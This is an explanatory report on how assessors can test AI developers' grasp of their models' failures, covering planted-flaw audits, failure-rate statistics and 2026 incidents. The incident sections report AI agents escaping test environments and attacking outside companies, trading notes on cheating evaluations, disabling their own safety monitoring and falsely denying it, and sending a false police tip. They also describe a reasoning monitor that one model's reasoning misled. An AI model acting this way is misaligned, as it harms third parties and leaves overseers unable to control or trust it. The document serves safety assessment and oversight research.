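*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested many more planted flaws. The researchers trained each of 56 models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time using the best tool, which has a second model write many varied prompts.

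The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Suppose an assessor plants one kind of flaw, and the team being assessed also finds 12 real failure modes. At these detection rates, Mills's formula would estimate a total of about 13 real failure modes if the planted flaw were the first behaviour and about 45 if it were the second. An assessor should plant several flaws of different kinds and report the range of estimates.

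How easily a planted flaw can be found also depends on how researchers planted it. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when researchers had also used the stronger method of training them not to confess. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a likely reason some planted flaws are easy to find. Training a model on one narrow subject leaves a strong trace in its internal activity, which researchers could read even when the model was processing unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects and would probably leave much weaker traces. This is Musa's objection again, and mixing unrelated material into the training data should partly address it.

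A planted-flaw test should also include models with nothing planted, because otherwise a team that reports flaws everywhere would get a perfect score. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* with five versions of an Anthropic model, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work and two of which they had left harmless. One researcher classified all five correctly, working for up to two hours with about 2,100 conversations produced by an automated auditor.

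The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was hard to spot among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A developer that looks only at average scores could miss a real failure in the same way. The test was fairly easy, though, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

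Planting a flaw in a large model takes too much work for a quick check. But Sheshadri and colleagues have released their altered models, so an assessor could mix a few of them with unaltered ones and see what a developer's staff find in a day. This would test how well the staff search for flaws, though not how well they know their own model.

### What clean test results can rule out

A developer may run thousands of tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests all passing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

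(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 200 clean tests rule out failure rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

Williams and colleagues used a more demanding version for GPT-5.4. Along with their forecasts from deployment simulation, they predicted that no new type of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate in real ChatGPT conversations. They planned to examine about 700,000 replies and assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times. They also assumed that there were at most ten new types, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that exceeded that rate, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one.

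A type expected to appear 20 times has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or about 0.003%. The simple rule of 3/*n* gives a lower threshold, about 0.0004%, mostly because it requires one sighting instead of ten.

The audit found no new type of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, any new misbehaviour occurred in fewer than about 1 in 35,000 replies. On a service that gives 100 million replies a day, a failure just below that threshold would still happen nearly 2,900 times a day.

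The limit of ten types hardly affects the result, since allowing 100 would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%. The assumption that the audit catches anything that appears ten times matters more. If the audit needs 30 examples, the threshold rises to about 0.0066%, and if it can't detect a certain kind of deception at all, the estimate puts no limit on how common that kind could be. As evidence of the audit's sensitivity, Williams and colleagues report that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though they acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence. An assessor could test the assumption by planting ten examples of an invented misbehaviour among the replies and checking whether the audit reports it.

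### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined claims that critical software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, would fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of 3/*n*, supporting such a claim would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also showed how little a clean record proves to somebody with no other evidence. A system that has run for *n* hours without failing then has a chance of only

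*n*/(*n* + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours without failing. For *t* = *n*, that is an even chance. If a coding assistant has completed 100,000 test sessions without a serious failure and will handle a million sessions a day after release, its chance of getting through the first day is 100,000/1,100,000, or about 9%.

An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it can collect trials much faster than an aircraft maker. But more trials help only if they resemble real use and somebody recognises the failures.

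Littlewood and Strigini thought that other kinds of evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar systems, could add only modest confidence. When a developer claims a failure rate far below 3/*n*, the assessor should ask what supports the claim. A permission check that prevents the model from deleting backups would be a good answer.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Researchers have found two ways to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by waiting for failures. Both use the model's next-token probabilities, which let researchers calculate the probability of a particular reply without seeing the model produce it.

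In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how the worst case changes as the number of queries grows. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with a particular bad behaviour. They then plot the highest of these probabilities against the number of queries. On suitable logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the much larger number of queries expected after release.

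Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing bomb-making instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, or to three quarters of its value. If it keeps shrinking at that rate with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. A developer that had tested only 1,000 queries would have good reason to worry, even though it would almost certainly have seen no failures.

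The forecast relies on the line staying straight and the test queries resembling real ones. Jones and colleagues hope past queries will often be representative, and suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive. But if criminals start using a new trick a week after release, a forecast based on older queries won't predict the result.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the failure more common and then correct for having done so. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, which produces harmful replies much more often. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model is to produce it:

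estimated rate = average of [harmful × *p*(reply)/*q*(reply)]

Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, *p* is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and *q* is the unsafe version's. If 200 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful and their average weight (*p*/*q*) is 1 in 100,000, the original model's rate is about 0.2 × 1/100,000, or 2 in a million. Sampling the original model directly would take about 500,000 replies to produce one harmful reply.

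This works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original model has a rare failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also estimates the risk for one query at a time, so somebody has to choose the queries. A team can use either method to estimate how rare a known danger is, but not to discover a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

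### Asking a team what it has missed

After any search for failures, the assessor should take a minute to ask the team what share of its model's failure modes it thinks it has found. A team that has found only half can keep close watch after release if it knows this, but may stop looking too early if it thinks it has found nearly all of them.

People can be surprisingly good at estimating how many defects they have missed. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, had 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom look for known defects in pieces of code and then estimate what share they had found. An engineer who finds 15 defects and thinks this is 75% of them implies a total of 20. The median error in these totals was zero, and the middle half were between 25% too low and 21% too high. These estimates were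 more accurate than the two-inspector estimates at NASA, though the documents were different. El Emam and colleagues found no sign that more experienced engineers gave better estimates.

Those engineers had little reason to exaggerate, but El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule may overstate how much it has found so that it can move on. A language model is also probably harder to judge than code, because an engineer can at least tell which parts of the code they skimmed.

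An assessor with two teams can check the answer immediately. Suppose the team that found 40 failure modes thinks it has found 80% of the total. It should then have found about 24 of the other team's 30, but it found only 12, far fewer than chance could explain. Its real share is probably no more than 40%, and lower still if the teams have the same blind spots. The team could write down the overlap it expects before anyone compares the lists, so that the assessor has a frozen forecast to score the same afternoon.

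The assessor should also ask the team where undiscovered failure modes are likely to be. If the team says it has hardly tested long sessions in which the model uses several tools, someone can spend a day searching there and a day searching an area the team considers well covered. If the first search turns up eight new failure modes and the second turns up one, the team has a good idea of where its undiscovered failure modes are.

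## Predicting incidents and reading how a team handles them

After release, an assessor can compare the number of failures with the number the team expected. A large gap means the team has misunderstood something about its system. The assessor can also look at how the team handles failures, since a team that knows its system well should notice a failure quickly, find the cause and keep it from happening again.

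### Forecasting failures from earlier failures

Software engineers have forecast failures since the 1970s with reliability growth models. These treat a program as having a limited number of faults, which engineers fix as they come to light, so failures become rarer over time. In the version that Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

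Here *a* is the number of failures the program would produce if people used it forever. The failure rate at any moment is *b* times the number of failures still to come.

Suppose Alder's engineers maintain the software that connects their coding assistant to users' files. From 20 weeks of failures, they estimate that *a* is 100 and *b* is 0.05 a week. The curve starts at 5 failures a week and reaches a total of about 63.2 by the end of week 20 and 69.9 by the end of week 24, so Alder should expect about 6.7 failures in weeks 21 to 24. If failures are independent, there is about a 92% chance that the number will be between 3 and 11. The chance of 15 or more is only about 0.4%, so that many failures would mean Alder's understanding of its system is almost certainly wrong.

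The count alone doesn't show why the software failed more often than forecast. The software may contain more faults than Alder thought, a recent fix may have added some, or more people may be using it. Ten of the 15 failures may also have the same cause, in which case the number of separate faults could be close to the forecast. The assessor should therefore count both failures and failure modes.

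Early in a product's life, the same data can fit very different curves. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.05, the expected total after eight weeks is 33 failures. With *a* = 200 and *b* = 0.024, it is about 35. Nobody could use eight weeks of data to tell which curve is right, yet about 67 failures are still to come under the first and about 165 under the second.

### Scoring the forecasts one at a time

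Growth models can give very different forecasts from the same failures, and a model that closely fits past failures may not predict the next ones well. In *Evaluation of Competing Software Reliability Predictions* (1986), Abdel-Ghaly, P. Y. Chan and Littlewood therefore replayed each program's history one failure at a time. They fitted a growth model to the failures up to a certain point, forecast the time until the next failure, and compared the forecast with the actual time. Then they added that time to the data and repeated the process.

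Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Abdel-Ghaly and colleagues could check where in it the real gap between failures fell. If the forecasts are good, about half of the real gaps will be shorter than their forecast medians, about a tenth will fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, and so on. If at least nine out of ten gaps are shorter than their medians, failures are probably arriving sooner than the model predicts, because this would happen only about 1% of the time with good forecasts. They also looked for errors that changed over time, because a model that is too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later can look fine on average.

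To compare two models, they multiplied the probability densities each model gave to the actual gaps between failures, then compared the two products. Suppose both models use an exponential distribution, one forecasts an average of 10 days until the next failure and the other forecasts 5, and the failure comes after 4 days. The densities are 0.1 × e^(−0.4) = 0.067 and 0.2 × e^(−0.8) = 0.090, which favours the 5-day forecast by a factor of 1.34. Ten results like this would favour it by a factor of about 19. This is the logarithmic score again, except that it multiplies densities instead of adding their logarithms.

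No growth model was best for every program, so the advice to engineers was to use whichever model had forecast well so far on their own program. An assessor can likewise score a team's judgement by how accurate its past forecasts were, whether they came from a formula or a meeting.

### Why each new AI model restarts the count

A growth curve describes one program that engineers steadily repair while people keep using it in much the same way. But AI developers replace the whole model every few months, and the new model may lose some failures and gain others. Lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example. Even retraining the same model to remove one failure can cause another, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The number of users also changes, so failures per million sessions are easier to forecast than failures per week.

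Another problem is that discovery dates depend on when the developer looks for failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 past test runs that had identified three incidents by its second day, the earliest of them from April. A growth curve fitted to the discovery dates would place all three in one week in July. The assessor should use the dates on which failures happened, and expect recent months to look better than they were, because some of their failures may not have been found yet.

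Growth curves still suit the software around a model, such as its permission checks and test environments, because engineers keep that software and repair it from one model to the next. For the model itself, the team can forecast how many incidents of each kind will occur in the next three months. If it expects λ independent incidents, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λ)

Suppose Alder's last model deleted users' work without permission twice in 4 million sessions, and Alder expects 6 million sessions next quarter. At the same rate, the baseline forecast is 3 incidents, or a 95% chance of at least one. Alder has since added a permission check and forecasts 0.5 incidents, or a 39% chance of at least one. If there are no incidents that quarter, Alder's logarithmic score is 0.5 and the baseline's is 3.0, where lower is better. If there is at least one, the scores are 0.93 and 0.05. One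 quarter can be quite informative when a team's forecast differs this much from the baseline, but for most kinds of serious incident the assessor will need to combine results across several kinds and several quarters.

### Whether a team's structure predicts failures

Some research predicts software failures from data about the people who built it. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), studied 3,404 compiled program files from Windows Vista, built from more than 50 million lines of code. They used eight measures to describe the organisation behind each file, including how many engineers had changed it, how many of those engineers had since left Microsoft, and how often it was edited. Another was how far down the hierarchy they could find one manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits. The rest mostly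 showed how widely the work was spread across departments.

They used these measures to predict which files would be failure-prone in the six months after release. Precision is the share of files labelled failure-prone that really were, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that the method labelled correctly. Both matter, because labelling every file failure-prone would give a recall of 100%. In Vista, the organisational measures did better than measures of the code or the number of bugs found before release.

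*Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues, 2015) repeated the study on part of another company's database software. The organisational measures predicted defects less well there, and a simple count of earlier bugs did much better than they did.

| Information used | Vista: precision | Vista: recall | Database: precision | Database: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
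| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |

The studies differ in ways that might explain this. Caglayan and colleagues predicted faults in 4,855 individual functions, which are much smaller than Vista's program files. They also couldn't use the number of engineers who had left, because none had. Four of the other seven measures seemed to help. Two of those four, the number of engineers and the number of edits, were so closely correlated (0.84) that both may partly measure how much the code had changed. Nagappan and colleagues had argued that all eight of their measures were necessary because a statistical technique produced eight components from them. Caglayan and colleagues point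 out that this technique always produces as many components as there are measures.

Physical distance between engineers seems to affect software failures less than one might expect. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared Vista components built by engineers in different places with components built by engineers who worked together. Caglayan and colleagues describe the differences in failures between the two groups as negligible.

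Neither study of organisational measures shows that reorganising a team would prevent failures. Important files may attract more engineers and also fail more often because they get more use, which would produce the same correlation. Both studies also fitted their formulas to two thirds of the components and tested them on the rest of the same product. An assessor who wants to predict failures before a release must learn from earlier releases, which is harder.

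Still, an assessor could turn these measures into quick questions for an AI developer, such as how many groups changed the training data since the last release, how many of the people who built a safety test have left, and who is responsible for checking that a test environment has no internet access. The last question would have been useful to ask Anthropic in 2026, because it attributed the open internet connection behind its July cases to a misunderstanding with the outside company that had built the tests. Nagappan and colleagues think their measures need at least 30 engineers and three levels of management, so the measures wouldn't suit a very small team.

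### What to record after an incident

An assessor can usually find four useful facts in an incident report and the developer's logs:

- how long the incident went unnoticed
- who noticed it first
- whether the team found a cause and tested it
- whether the same kind of failure happened again after the fix

The assessor should also check the dated risk list or forecasts to see whether the team had foreseen the incident. A team can respond well to a failure it never expected, or take months to notice one it had predicted. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their incidents for an outsider to try this.

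### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the models had been exchanging notes on how to cheat in cybersecurity tests throughout May and June, and staff didn't notice for weeks. Staff then spotted an escape and cleaned up the system, but they missed a second escape two days later. They shut the models down only after the intrusion at another company. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) also lists a breach at Modal, a cloud computing company, and reports that OpenAI widened its internal investigation.

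OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By 24 July, about three months after the first case, Anthropic had found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and the company that built the tests. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, so the incidents might never have been discovered without the search. In August, while collecting records for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

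Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

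In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July and says that the police learned of it from Anthropic on a Wednesday in October, which must have been the 7th, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An assessor should ask both when the developer noticed an incident and when it told those affected. Here, the delay would reflect slow monitoring if Anthropic noticed the tip in early October, but slow reporting if it noticed in July.

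Developers can be slow to detect an incident even when the model didn't hide what it was doing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception, but no agent in those cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if developers had applied it. Anthropic likewise found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four cases. It discovered one incident in July that someone reading the right records could have stopped in April.

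Outsiders found some of the other incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, six independent investigators reported ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. The agents hadn't hacked these sites and had mostly left messages on them, but the reports suggest OpenAI's own search was incomplete.

### What the developers had foreseen

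Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, though its earlier system cards had described milder versions of the same tendencies. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Under the marking scheme for risk lists, those entries would be broad matches. A precise match would be an entry like "in a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the targets are real, the model may attack real ones". Anthropic had never run such a test but has since added one.

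Other people had also expected something of the kind. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, on 6 August 2026, has a title that makes a claim about earlier beliefs, but only after the event. A dated forecast would be better evidence, and it would need to give the kind of system, the period and a probability. A forecast such as "An AI agent will eventually leave its test environment" deserves little credit because it is so likely to come true.

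Anthropic's July figures show how an assessor could score such a forecast. The three cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Four of those six runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company, so the assessor could count three separate incidents instead of six. A team that had forecast one intrusion per 100,000 such runs would have expected about 1.4 in total. Under that forecast, the chance of three or more incidents is about 17%, which is weak evidence against it. Treating all the runs as independent would make the forecast look badly wrong, because the chance of six or more intrusions is only about 0.3%.

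### Whether the team found a cause and tested it

In July, Anthropic attributed its three incidents mainly to an operational failure. It said it had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic also reported "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

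If a mistaken belief was the cause, giving a model better evidence that the targets were real should have stopped the attacks. In the weeks after July, Anthropic tested this by restarting models partway through the recorded incidents with altered evidence. The three models responded differently:

- Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
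- Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, and had assumed that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised this, the model went ahead much less often.
- The newest model, which had stopped during the incident, usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Its good behaviour may have been luck.

In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said it believed. It now blames recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. An assessor should give Anthropic credit for testing its first account and publishing the result. But the first account was the more flattering one, and Anthropic had published it within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure,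 in a post that stressed how different the two companies' incidents were. Early explanations from any developer deserve some suspicion until someone has tested them.

Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training but didn't find a definitive one. The habit didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, so the training tasks don't seem to reward it directly. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour made the habit rarer on a separate test, so a team can understand a problem well enough to reduce it without knowing where it came from. The operational cause is much clearer, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

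By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent ones, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In these cases, the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

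Admitting this is better than publishing a confident guess, but OpenAI still doesn't understand the failure. The suggested cause is at least testable. If persistence is the cause, agents should weaken their monitoring more often when it keeps them from finishing a task, and rarely when it doesn't. Even if that prediction held, persistence wouldn't obviously explain the false denial.

The false police tip may have a simpler cause, a gap in the model's instructions. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had forbidden several actions, including logging in, entering personal data and buying anything, but not submitting forms. An engineer could add a rule against submitting forms and repeat the task a few hundred times on copies of similar pages. If the false tips stopped, the missing rule would be a sufficient explanation for practical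 purposes, though the assessor might still wonder why the model needed a rule to keep it from lying to the police. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, but that explanation fits this case less well than the others.

### Whether the same kind of failure came back

A repeated failure counts against a team's understanding only if it happens after the team thought it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's second escape, two days after the clean-up, is a clear example. The false police tip doesn't count, because it came five days before Anthropic began its search.

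Another group of incidents is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI made this public on 4 August, five days after Anthropic's first report, so the tests almost certainly took place before any fix and don't show that one failed. They do suggest that the accidental internet connection was only part of the explanation, since the model also misbehaved when it was given access on purpose.

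Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test whether newer models behaved better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic doubts how well this improvement carries over to real systems, because the newer models said each time that they thought the environment was simulated.

A developer needs fewer clean runs to show that a failure has become less common than to show that it is now rare. Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of about 21%. If a new model still failed at that rate, the chance of 13 clean runs in a row would be about 5%, so that result would be decent evidence of some improvement. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the developer would need 59 clean runs in a row.

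Better monitoring can prevent harm even if the model still misbehaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new system that blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to leave its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. When Anthropic later checked its monitors against the recorded incidents, the live blocking systems reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Replaying old incidents takes little effort, and an assessor can ask any developer to do it.

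### Anthropic's change of risk rating

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the cybersecurity incidents also led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Raising the rating was reasonable, because the incidents showed that Anthropic's tests could miss serious misbehaviour. It also means that the earlier rating was too confident by Anthropic's later judgement.

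A surprise like this can greatly reduce how much a developer should trust its tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its tests are missing a serious tendency to misbehave. If they are, it expects an 80% chance of discovering an incident like these within a year, and if they aren't, a 5% chance. After such an incident, the chance that its tests are missing something serious rises from 5% to about 46%. The chance of a catastrophe would rise much less, because most misbehaviour that tests miss wouldn't lead to one.

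Nobody can tell whether Anthropic changed its risk rating by the right amount, because "very low" and "low" aren't probabilities. Moving from one to the other could mean the risk rose tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or only doubled, from 1% to 2%. If a developer attached numbers to its ratings, outsiders could score its predictions for at least the more common kinds of harm, and the developer would have to decide how much an incident had changed its estimate.

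An assessor can also learn from the direction in which a team's risk ratings change over several reports. If the ratings use everything the team knows, nobody should be able to predict whether the next change will be up or down. One rise means little, but if incidents kept forcing the rating up in report after report, the team would probably have been underestimating the risk. The models also change between reports, so the assessor should ask the team how much of each rise comes from new evidence about old models and how much from the new models themselves.

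Anthropic also admitted uncertainty without an incident forcing it to. It said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in model capabilities. Such an admission is useful to an assessor because it shows where a team's measurements have stopped working, even though it also means the team knows less.

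### When open developers look worse than silent ones

Anthropic and OpenAI appear in this section because they published what went wrong. A developer that never searched its records would have a shorter list of incidents and might look safer. Suppose one developer's system causes 20 incidents in a year, and the developer finds 15 and publishes them all. Another developer's system causes 60, but that developer finds 10 and publishes 2. A ranking by published incidents would make the second system look safer, although it caused three times as many.

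Detection times can also make a more careful developer look worse. If a developer notices ten incidents within a day and never discovers another ten, its median detection time is one day. A more careful developer that finds the second ten after six months has a median of about three months. Anthropic's seven-month delay is on record only because the company kept looking, so an assessor should ask how far back each developer has searched before comparing their times.

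Incident records are still useful despite these biases, but the assessor should avoid rewarding a low count. A fairer test uses lists compiled by outsiders, such as METR's and the OECD's. Suppose outsiders have documented ten incidents involving a developer's system, and the developer had already recorded seven of them in a dated private log. Then it probably finds around 70% of incidents of the kind that outsiders can see. A developer doesn't lower its score by publishing more incidents, but it will score badly if it doesn't look for them. Like other capture-recapture estimates, this one doesn't cover incidents that neither side can see.

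Tests by an outside body can reduce the bias, because the tester decides what to report. AISI's account covered more than one developer. According to Scientific American, 17 of the actions in it came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would also need the number of runs for each model and the same instructions in every run. Outside testers can make the same kinds of mistakes as developers. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts and had no purpose-built system for watching the tests in real time.

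The assessor can also ask what evidence a developer has that its searches work. After missing the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is encouraging, but a method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Planting realistic fake incidents among the records would give a better estimate of the share the search catches, for little extra work.

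A planted incident can also measure detection time. A few people at the developer could have an agent in a test environment contact a server the company owns, without telling the monitoring staff, and time how long the staff take to notice. The staff could first write down how long they think detection will take. A developer that stays silent about its incidents would have no advantage over an open one, because both would face the same incident on a known date.

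## Judging a developer from its published record

An insurer or a journalist can read what a developer publishes without asking permission, whereas planting a fake incident in the developer's logs requires inside access. The published documents contain some dated predictions and some outcomes to compare them with. They rarely allow a complete assessment, mainly because developers seldom publish what their staff expected before seeing the results.

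### What each document can show

| Document | What an outsider can score | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Forecast rates of misbehaviour, and which risks the developer chose to test | What staff expected the tests to show |
| Risk report | The listed routes to a catastrophe, and changes in the ratings | Probabilities |
| Safety framework | Danger thresholds that the developer set in advance | When it expects to reach them |
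| Outside review | How well the evidence supports the developer's claims | The private evidence |
| Incident report | What went wrong and when staff noticed | Whether anyone had warned of it |

The last gap matters a lot for incident prediction. After Anthropic disclosed its three cybersecurity incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar listed questions that it said the company had not fully answered. These included whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned that such an incident might happen, and which models and what period the 141,006 test runs covered. A dated warning would show that somebody understood the danger and that the company didn't act on it. Details of the runs would let an outsider calculate a separate rate for each model.

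Developers revise their documents, so an outsider should save a copy of each one on the day it appears. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and recorded six changes to it by the end of the month. One change removed a chart after six days, and another corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. A dated change log is good practice, but a reader who wants the original chart or scores still needs the original card.

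The Astra card also shows how easily a developer could publish more. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after it finished training Astra. One measures how often a model looks for a way around a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. If staff had written down the rate they expected from Astra before running the test, outsiders could have scored their prediction, which they could not have copied from an earlier card.

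In some documents, the developer at least says what would change its mind. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, has a section on observations that could change its risk assessment. An outsider can compare later incidents with this section and see whether the developer revised its assessment accordingly.

### How three developers compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
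|---|---|---|---|
| Main dated prediction | Rates of misbehaviour, or changes in them | A rating in words for each threat | Capability levels that call for precautions |
| Risk list | Categories of misbehaviour | Routes to catastrophe | Areas of severe risk |
| Main difficulty for scoring | The measurements change between cards | The ratings aren't probabilities | Few numbers about the future |

OpenAI's forecasts are the easiest to score because they are numbers. But outsiders depend on OpenAI to publish the actual rates, and it has said that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts. In the Astra card, OpenAI also tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour in coding, up from 6. Tracking more categories is sensible, but outsiders can't compare the new totals with older ones unless OpenAI also reports the original six separately.

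Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four threats. It calls the risk of sabotage by a model "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon low "but with substantial uncertainty". An assessor can't calculate a Brier score from these phrases, but the report's list of risks is more useful. It gives eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or hiding weaknesses in code. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report gave nine, including leaks that damage the developer, so an assessor can see how the list has changed.

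None of the eight entries describes a model attacking outside companies during a test, as happened here. The closest is "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself out and runs on its own, but it matches only loosely. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of the incidents, so they must bear on the risk that the list was supposed to cover. This holds even if Anthropic replies that the list covers only routes to catastrophe and the incidents were far less serious.

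Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August report changed one of February's ratings from "very low" to "low" in hindsight. The August report also disclosed a gap in a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report, written during that period, listed such filters among Anthropic's protections. An assessor should ask when staff first noticed the gap, since a team can understand its model well and still be wrong about its safeguards.

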